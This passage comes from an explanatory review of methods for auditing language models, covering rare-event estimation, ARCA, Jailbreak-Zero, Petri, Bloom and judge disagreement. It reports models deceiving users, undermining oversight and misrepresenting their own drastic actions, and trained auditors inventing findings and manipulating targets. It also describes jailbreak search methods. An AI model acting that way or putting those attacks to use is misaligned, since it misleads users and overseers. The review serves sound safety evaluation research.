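4. Add up the weights and divide by 100.

| Answer | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws | Expected sum of weights |
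|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.998 | 0.5 | not counted | 50 | 0 |
| "You cannot appeal" | 0.0015 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Wrong department | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 20 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 0.20, and dividing by 100 gives 0.002, the correct rate. A real run will differ a little. With 34 answers of the first wrong kind and 17 of the second, for instance, the estimate is 0.0021. In general, for k answers x_1 to x_k from the proposal q, with p as the target and h equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

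(1/k) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i)

In this example, the typical error after 100 draws is about 11 per cent of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 42,000 draws to be as accurate, and 100 plain draws would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no failures.

The saving depends on the proposal failing in the same ways as the target. Suppose the assistant also invents a deadline for appeals once in 1,000 answers, but the proposal does so only once in 10,000. Each such answer then has a weight of 10. In 99 runs out of 100, this failure will not appear, and the estimated failure rate will be about 0.2 per cent instead of the true 0.3. In the remaining run, it will appear once and add 10 percentage points to the estimate. The method is still correct on average, but an auditor who runs it once will probably underestimate the failure rate.

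Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the target that gives harmful answers more readily, and blended it with the original to keep the two close. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also widens the gap between the two models' probabilities and makes the weights more erratic. The team therefore chose a setting automatically, using a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. In their experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, where it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size.

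The precision of these comparisons is limited by the use of 10,000 plain draws. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 would give an estimated rate of 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The team left out requests whose plain draws contained no harmful answer. Some of their other estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling.

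Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got worse results from the same method. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 draws, for comparison with their own method, and reported errors of 31, 44 and 129 per cent for three kinds of harmful request. Their proposal seems to have been poor. For disinformation, 2.3 per cent of its answers were harmful, against 2.6 per cent for the original model, so it offered no advantage over plain sampling. The retest is stronger evidence that a good proposal can be hard to find than that the method fails with a good one.

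Their own method needs no proposal because it draws only from the original model, but it continues more of the promising drafts. Suppose the program has 100 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five of them seem to be heading towards the behaviour. It continues 50 drafts from each group, repeating the suspicious ones, and keeps each group's total weight the same. Each harmless-looking draft then has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019, and each suspicious one 0.05/50 = 0.001. If three of the suspicious drafts and none of the others end in the behaviour, the estimate is 0.003, whereas 100 plain draws could only give a multiple of 0.01.

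Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the drafts. A bad grouping only makes it less precise. On the same three kinds of request, their estimates were off by 14, 16 and 26 per cent, although the reference value for the last one was based on about 25 harmful answers and was uncertain by about 20 per cent. For a much rarer event, a toxic continuation with a probability of about one in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, their best grouping was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability being measured, so an auditor could not rely on a single run.

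### How much the wording matters

Even an exact elicitation probability applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the refusals. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated an elicitation probability of about one in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, but 28 per cent for the most dangerous rewording, which did little more than swap in near-synonyms. The worst of 25 versions overstates the usual effect of rewording, but a user who keeps rephrasing a question selects among versions in the same way. To predict how a model will behave in use, an auditor therefore has to know how elicitation probabilities vary across prompts.

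### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

Jones and colleagues try to predict how high the highest elicitation probability will climb as the number of prompts grows. They measure it on a small test set and extrapolate:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
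3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score above each. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for roughly the top one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten scores and the logarithms of the shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then about one in 4,400. For 100,000 prompts it is one in 160, and for a million it is one in 22. Evaluators can therefore use a test that produced no failures to predict that a larger set of prompts will include some that fail regularly.

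The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight, and justify this mainly by analogy with regularities in how models improve during training.

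They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

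In a safety audit, forecasting too low is usually more dangerous than forecasting too high. The method underestimated the worst case 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a second experiment, the team varied the standing instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were too low 23.9 per cent of the time in that experiment.

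A fixed sentence is a rough measure of harmful help, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling full answers and checking them for a key ingredient or technique. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but extended only to 10,000 prompts.

Even if no single prompt looks dangerous, a failure can be likely across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure when the model answers them all once. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell-curve method.

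Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. If they split the rewordings at random, as they describe, nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test would then show that the predictions hold for new wordings, but not whether they hold for new subjects.

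Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

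Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is random variation in the highest test scores, which usually pushes the forecast up and may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates less than half the time. The second arises if the true curve bends, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and always pushes the forecast down. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of an attack that works differently.

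To make the forecast more accurate, they fine-tuned small models so that the highest scores would follow the line more closely. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts, with a gentler form of training. The method could help a developer who is willing to retrain a model to get a more accurate audit, but an outside auditor can't retrain the model.

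### Probabilities below one in 100,000

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem in a form where estimates can be checked exactly. Their models always output the most probable token, so only the prompt is random. The task, which they called low-probability estimation, is to estimate the probability that a random prompt will make the model output a particular token. They tried it on very small transformers with one, two or four layers, whereas current chatbots have dozens. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code.

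They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion). Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536).

With that budget, plain sampling almost always returns an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling samples more often from prompts that are likely to produce the target token. It gave the most accurate estimates overall, but it can also return zero if the search never finds a prompt that produces the token.

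They give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled 256-bit number. Searching for a prompt that produces a given hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of getting that hash as one in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

This is why they are interested in methods that do not search for prompts. One of these runs the model on random prompts and records its internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect events far too rare to appear among the originals. The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the method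 beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models and range of probabilities. They found that the pairing method tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes variations on them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If one in ten passes at each of seven thresholds, the estimated probability is 10^−7. The estimates were closer to the true values on average but more scattered from token to token. They also depend on a statistical model of what typical activations look like, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any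 possible prompt.

Which of the two is better depends on the cost of guessing too low. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. By this measure, the pairing method does better than Parulekar and Liu's because it tends to overestimate, which carries the smaller penalty. When the two penalties are roughly equal, Parulekar and Liu's method does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model. An auditor looking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but a team with few people to follow up alarms might not.

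The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no auditor of a real system would have. Parulekar and Liu instead designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set the relative penalty for guessing too low.

The true values are known only roughly at the bottom of the range. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48 per cent. More importantly, nobody has shown that these results carry over to large models, natural prompts or behaviours longer than one token. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

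### What the auditor has to supply

All of these methods need prompts that represent the use in question. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and suggest that developers draw on past usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that real prompts can change as attackers adapt to a model and users find new purposes for it. Wu and Hilton propose constructing a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic action under it. In principle, this would cover even a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. However, the probabilities could be extremely small, and no method has yet measured probabilities that small for complex behaviour in a large model.

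The auditor also needs a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the behaviour itself, and usually needs more than black-box access. Extrapolating from repeated samples requires only the ability to send prompts, but the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues requires the target's weights, and the other methods for behaviours too rare for plain sampling use its internal activations or gradients. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that methods that make failures more common may be dangerous even in a test, because they deliberately produce many severe failures. Extrapolation avoids this danger but relies on the shape of the curve.

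Finally, someone has to specify the behaviour before estimating how often it occurs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how likely rare outputs are from exploring what they look like, but both begin with a chosen measure of the model's text. Changing that measure afterwards can make the estimate inaccurate. In that paper, Liu and colleagues set up several methods to find highly toxic stories, then lowered the threshold to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The two methods that had steered towards the original target underestimated the new probability by about 60 per cent, because they had rarely sampled the milder stories. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples from the unaltered model, had errors of about 1 to 14 per cent.

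## Searching for failures with people, optimisers and AI auditors

An auditor who samples prompts at random finds failures only by chance. A search uses what the auditor already knows, including the model's earlier answers, to choose prompts that are more likely to cause a failure. It can find a one-in-a-million failure in a few dozen attempts if the earlier answers indicate which prompts to try next. It also needs an idea of what to look for, which may come from a person, a written policy or another language model.

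### Hand-written tests and AdaTest++

In the simplest search, a person who suspects a weakness writes prompts to expose it and reads the answers. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) observed in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* that company red teams depend on human creativity, are sometimes ad hoc and often lack coverage. Their tool, AdaTest++, adds a language model that writes tests on request. The tester types an instruction such as "Write sentences about friendship", and the tool runs the resulting sentences through the model being audited. The tester then marks each answer as a pass, a fail or "not sure" and files it under a topic. The test-writing model can also write variations on any test the tester has saved.

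The tool also offers templates based on how six specialists in algorithmic harm carried out an audit. One of them was testing a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. It labelled a complaint about not being invited to a best friend's wedding as positive, and the specialist guessed that it would mislabel text whenever good news came before bad. With a template, a less experienced tester can generate a batch of similar sentences to test a guess like this.

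Six employees of a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier for bias, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. The tool's language model wrote 80 per cent of the tests that exposed failures in the classifier, and 64 per cent of those that exposed failures in the bot. People supplied most of the starting ideas. One tester began with arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. The three who tested the classifier started from a list of 13 kinds of identity bias in earlier research, and did no open exploration.

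Testers found some failures by accident. One tester noticed that the bot sometimes just restated the question as its answer, and opened a new topic to look for more cases. The tester still had to recognise the odd answer as a failure worth pursuing.

On average, the testers found 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier studies reported 0.2 to 0.5 for a checklist method and 0.6 to 2 for the original AdaTest, but testers in those studies had a narrower topic and some tests to start from. The trial had only six people and no comparison group, so it can't show that AdaTest++ was faster. Testers were unsure about 13 per cent of the tests they saved for the bot, compared with 3 per cent for the classifier, which suggests that open-ended answers are harder to mark.

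### ARCA: auditing as an optimisation problem

In the same year, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, handed the search to an algorithm called ARCA. A person first writes a formula that scores how strongly a prompt x and an output o show the behaviour of interest. To look for harmless prompts with abusive answers, for instance, the score φ(x, o) is high if x contains no abusive words and o contains some. ARCA then looks for the x and o that maximise

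φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model answers x with o, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Without the second term, the search could return a polite question followed by an insult that the model would never produce. If p(o | x) is above one half, every token of o must have had a probability above one half when the model reached it, so the model will give exactly that answer at temperature zero. In practice, much lower probabilities were often enough.

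The search changes one token at a time:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. Pick one position and hold all the others fixed.
3. Estimate the value of the objective for every token in the vocabulary that could go there.
4. Calculate the exact value for the few most promising tokens and keep the best.
5. Move to the next position, and continue until the model really does give that output and the score passes a threshold, or until the allowed number of rounds runs out.

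Step 3 uses an estimate to save computing. An exact answer for GPT-2 would require running the model once for each of its 50,257 tokens. ARCA instead gets the probability of every candidate, given the tokens before it, from a single run. It estimates how a candidate would affect the tokens after it using gradients, which measure how the objective responds to small changes in a token's numerical representation. ARCA averages the gradients over several randomly chosen tokens, because a gradient is accurate only near the point where it was calculated.

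Jones and colleagues ran ARCA on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make abusive statements about celebrities, as well as French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. They also had it search for prompts that would produce the name of each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 58 per cent on GPT-J, compared with 58 and 50 per cent for an earlier method called AutoPrompt. Some of these prompts revealed false or outdated information in the models. For example, GPT-2 still named a former governor of Florida as governor.

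ARCA often failed to find prompts that existed. When it searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce specific three-token toxic comments, its average success rate was 58 per cent, even counting only the comments that at least one run of some method had elicited. A failed run was therefore weak evidence that the model would never produce the comment.

When the team used a neural network to measure toxicity, the search found non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic, so they switched to a cruder score that adds up ratings for individual tokens. Many of the prompts were also gibberish. To get readable ones, the team rewarded fluent text and fixed the opening words by hand, for example with a celebrity's name. People had then supplied the behaviour to search for, the way to measure it and often the subject.

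ARCA also needs the target model's gradients, so an auditor with black-box access can't run it directly. Prompts found on one model may work on another, but not reliably. Of 100 short prompts that drew toxic comments from GPT-2, a fifth also drew toxic text from GPT-3. Jones and colleagues list two further limits. ARCA can't find failures that no single prompt, output or score can capture, and it can't certify that a failure is absent.

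### Language models that write the prompts

Most newer tools have a language model write the prompts in ordinary language. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a person supplies a policy, which is a short description of a whole class of harmful content. An attack model reads the policy and writes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, coming up with both the particular requests and the ways to disguise them. A small open model answers each prompt five times, a judge marks the answers, and the prompts with five harmful answers are then tried on the real target.

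Hu and colleagues compared *Jailbreak-Zero* with GCG on HarmBench, a public list of harmful behaviours. GCG came after ARCA and, like it, swaps individual tokens and tends to produce gibberish. On Llama 3 8B, GCG elicited 44 per cent of the listed behaviours and *Jailbreak-Zero* elicited all of them. On GPT-4o, GCG elicited 12.5 per cent and *Jailbreak-Zero* 99.5 per cent. On Claude 3.5, the figures were 3 and 96 per cent. GCG's results on the closed models are partly due to its need for gradients, which those models don't expose, but the gap was also large on Llama, where gradients are available.

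The 99.5 per cent is the share of behaviours for which a search through a thousand or more prompts found at least one that worked. It doesn't mean GPT-4o complied with 99.5 per cent of harmful requests.

### Petri and the auditor agent

Both ARCA and *Jailbreak-Zero* look for single prompts that produce bad answers. Some failures need a longer interaction to appear, such as when an assistant hides a mistake after several steps of work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor agent to simulate such interactions.

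An audit begins with a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe what to try. Suppose the seed is: "The target works for a bank. Let it discover that the bank wrongly refused hundreds of loans, then have a manager ask for a reassuring summary." The auditor agent writes the target's standing instructions, invents a tool for searching the bank's files and plays the manager. When the target calls the tool, the auditor makes up the search results. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also roll the conversation back, so if the target gives an honest summary, the manager can press harder from an earlier point. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on behaviours such as deceiving the user, helping with misuse or taking drastic action nobody requested.

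Anthropic's *Petri* describes a first-release run of 111 seeds on 14 frontier models that drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Two different auditor agents each ran all the seeds on every model, and three judge models scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model.

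Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, rarely deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Earlier models much more often lied about their actions or gave answers that could help someone make dangerous drugs or plan an attack. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action without being asked. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users unusually often. The judges' scores pointed to the problem, but the researchers had to read the transcripts to see that Grok 4 would act on its own initiative and then misrepresent what it had done when questioned.

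The researchers say they spend most of their seed-writing time thinking of possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and drop those that seem unlikely to reveal much. This makes the collection good at provoking failures, but it may favour the kinds of failure that older models had. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) instead takes its test ideas from US court records, so each test starts from a real crime.

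For version 2.0, the researchers made the scenarios more realistic by hiding opportunities for misbehaviour among routine material and placing them later in the conversation. Several models then took less unprompted action. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A model that overlooks a file of incriminating emails gets the same good score for restraint as one that reads it and acts sensibly.

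The current version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently. Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that no AI company controls it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that software's real instructions and tools. The auditor can no longer invent these, but the target should behave more like the product people use. The add-on also reduces variation between runs, a weakness that *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* attributes to the auditor improvising a new setting each time.

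Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three approaches, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and use.

### Bloom and the single behaviour

Petri spreads its effort over many behaviours, so it may have only a few scenarios for any one of them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that concentrates on a single behaviour, which the researcher names. The tool generates many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, then measures how often it appears and how severe it is. Anthropic explains that Bloom was built partly because fixed tests take a long time to write and can leak into the training data of later models. If a set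 of tests leaks, Bloom can produce a new one.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours on 16 models. Bloom's scores agreed closely with their own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour once somebody has described it. But the frequency it reports applies only to its own scenarios. If Bloom found that the bank's assistant flattered customers in 30 per cent of scenarios designed to invite flattery, the figure for real customers could be 3 per cent or 0.03 per cent.

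Anthropic has since connected the two tools. An auditor can use Petri to notice a problem and Bloom to examine it more closely.

### Training a model to be a better auditor

An auditor agent is usually a general-purpose model instructed to investigate, but developers can also train one for the job. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their attack model on its own results, using the prompts that worked best against a particular target as good examples and weaker ones as bad examples. The attack model learned which topics and phrasings got past that target.

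Training an auditor to investigate more generally is harder because someone has to define a good investigation. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried several definitions in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts the model to earn more. Rosu and Wang first rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, based on how alarming its transcripts looked. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the target until the target confessed to something.

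Next, they hid a behaviour in the target's standing instructions and gave the auditor a simple yes-or-no reward. This auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Auditors trained with the two rewards invented findings or announced conclusions they hadn't established.

Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. They also made half of the training targets harmless, so that the auditor had to learn when there was nothing to find. After three passes through the training material, Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus at 13.1, although the reward did not directly target realism.

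The trained auditor's approach also changed. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that their best model had settled on controlled experiments. It varied the wording and scenario and compared the target's responses, instead of pushing for a confession.

This auditor forms its own hypotheses about the target, which an ARCA search cannot do. But its training rewarded it for finding behaviours that people had planted, so its success is weaker evidence that it can find kinds of failure that nobody has planted.

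### Dividing the work between people and AI

Some 2026 research keeps people in the search and gives the AI specific tasks. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing shopping assistants, which recommend products in conversation. One agent suggests prompts, another flags answers that may be failures, and a third drafts the report. The human auditor chooses what to test, decides what counts as a failure and approves what goes into the report.

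Seventy-one people audited with and without this help. The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent with the help, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. The suggestions also influenced what auditors tried next and could narrow it, so they may have discouraged some people from thinking of other ideas.

The design left the final judgement to the human auditors, but they often accepted the agent's assessments and draft reports with little change. This matters for a shopping assistant because whether a recommendation is a failure can depend on the customer's situation. A cheap bicycle helmet may be fine for one customer and dangerous for another, and an auditor who merely approves the agent's verdict adds little knowledge of such cases.

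Park and colleagues then showed the results to four people who work on responsible AI in industry. Along with a summary of failures, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding and whether an attack still worked after a fix. They also expected somebody to test and maintain the auditing agents.

### What coverage and diversity scores measure

Several tools report scores that seem to measure an audit's coverage. Some are percentages of a defined set, such as a list of harm policies, which can omit behaviours nobody thought of. Others are only counts or averages.

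Hu and colleagues define coverage over a grid of 14 harm policies and eight languages, which gives 112 pairs. A pair counts as covered if the attack model finds more than 1,000 different successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. They define diversity as the number of separate topics among 1,000 successful prompts for each pair, averaged over the grid. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes five kinds of coverage for agents, based on the tools they use, the decision paths they follow, the states they reach, the language models they run on and the boundary cases in the tests.

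| Score | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success in Hu and colleagues | Listed behaviours that at least one prompt elicited | All behaviours on the list |
| Coverage in Hu and colleagues | Policy and language pairs with over 1,000 successful prompts | 112 pairs |
| Diversity in Hu and colleagues | Topics among the successful prompts | No fixed total |
| Tool coverage in Bhardwaj | Tools that the tests have exercised | Tools available to the agent |
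| Average score in Anthropic | The judges' scores on one quality | All transcripts from 181 seeds, for each auditor and judge |

Bhardwaj uses "coverage" to mean what the tests exercised, whether or not anything went wrong, while Hu and colleagues use it to mean where attacks succeeded. Coverage in the second sense will be lower if the model is safer, but also if the attack model is weaker. Because of the threshold, a pair with 900 working attacks counts as uncovered, just like a pair with none, though a developer would presumably want to know about all 900.

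An attack model can reach high coverage by repeating one effective trick in every part of the grid. Hu and colleagues introduced the diversity score to detect this, and found a trade-off between coverage and diversity when computing time is limited. But the score doesn't show how many topics were missed. If successful prompts fall into 50 topics, an auditor can't tell whether 60 exist or 6,000. The count also depends on how finely the software groups the prompts. Putting mortgages and car loans in one topic gives a lower count than separating them.

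The percentage covered by tests is easier to interpret when the list of things to test is short and complete. If an agent has exactly ten tools, a tester can verify that the tests have used all ten. Many failures are still possible, since a payment tool can work properly in every test and later send money to the wrong person. Coverage is harder to measure for the states an agent can reach. Bhardwaj describes the state space of an agent based on a language model as effectively infinite, so any percentage of it depends on grouping states together.

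Petri's averages have a similar weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. They depend on how many seeds give a model an opportunity to show the behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model deceives users in half of the scenarios that give it a reason to, and 10 of 111 seeds give it one. Its average rate of deception is 5 in 111, or 4.5 per cent. Adding 70 seeds, 24 of which give it a reason, raises the rate to 17 in 181, or 9.4 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

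Anthropic therefore advises readers to use the scores to compare models and not to interpret them as absolute rates. Even a comparison can depend on the mix of seeds. If one model deceives users about money and another about medicine, a collection with more financial seeds than medical ones will make the first model look worse.

An auditor can also run every test on a list and still miss an entire kind of behaviour that the list leaves out. Version 2.0 of Petri extended its original library of 111 seeds to cover collusion between several AI agents, and situations in which the target can call on another model that has no safety training. Both were already possible in October 2025, but running all 111 original seeds would not have revealed that they were missing.

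### What a search can establish

A search can prove that a failure exists with one clear transcript, and other people can rerun the prompt to see how often the failure recurs. But the strength of the proof depends on how accurate the judge is, as the search that fooled a toxicity classifier showed. A failure in an invented scenario may also have no equivalent in real life.

An auditor can't learn from such a search how common failures are in use, because the search deliberately looks for bad cases. Roughly half of the tests that people saved in the AdaTest++ trial exposed a failure, but GPT-3 did not get half of all questions wrong. Importance sampling could in principle correct for this, but the auditor would need to know how likely each prompt is in real use, which nobody knows for a long conversation with an imaginary bank manager.

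Nor does an unsuccessful search prove that no failures remain, as ARCA's record with three-token comments shows.

Comparing independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many failures remain unfound. Suppose two auditors examine the bank's assistant separately. One finds 20 kinds of failure and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second auditor has found a quarter of the first one's list. If that auditor has also found a quarter of all the kinds that exist, the total is about 60, and together the two have found only 30. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The overlap can be small in practice. Rastogi and colleagues report that their six testers, split between two targets, created 27 topics of their own, of which only two overlapped.

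The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, some failures are more obvious than others, and auditors tend to find the same obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. AI auditors add to the problem if they share blind spots. If two copies of one auditor found the same 20 failures, the estimated total would be 20, however many others they had both missed. Park and colleagues warn that automated attackers may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test, and in the AdaTest++ trial GPT-3 both wrote tests and answered them.

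## How far results depend on the tester and the judge

An audit result depends on the tester and the judge as well as the target. Researchers measure the effect of each by keeping the target fixed and changing only the tester or only the judge. If the bank's assistant did well with one auditor agent and badly with another, at least part of the difference would come from the auditors.

### The rule behind the rate

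An open-ended answer has no answer key, so its score depends on the rule the judge applies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks a model for fake news. The model writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. A program that only looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as a success, but a human reader might decide that the joke couldn't harm anyone.

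Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see where their definitions of harm came from. Only five developed their own, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

The team then ran eight of the evaluators from these papers on the same answers. They used GCG, the token-swapping attack, to put the 520 AdvBench requests to a Llama-2 and a Llama-3 model. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The table compares those labels with the labels from two automatic classifiers.

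| Scored by | Successful attacks on Llama-2 | Successful attacks on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 could appear more robust than the other model under the HarmBench classifier and less robust under OpenAI Moderation, although the human labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 human-labelled failures, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human did not count as failures. Almost all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

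All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 answers that the human had labelled as harmful. Even a single judge's scores can give very different rates, depending on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 did.

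The human labels follow rules too. For weapons or hacking, the annotator counted any answer that supplied steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer also had to be capable of causing harm. Another person might set different rules, and Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

Large differences between attacks appeared with every evaluator. All eight rated GCG far below an attack that disables refusal inside the network, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

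### When two attack success rates can be compared

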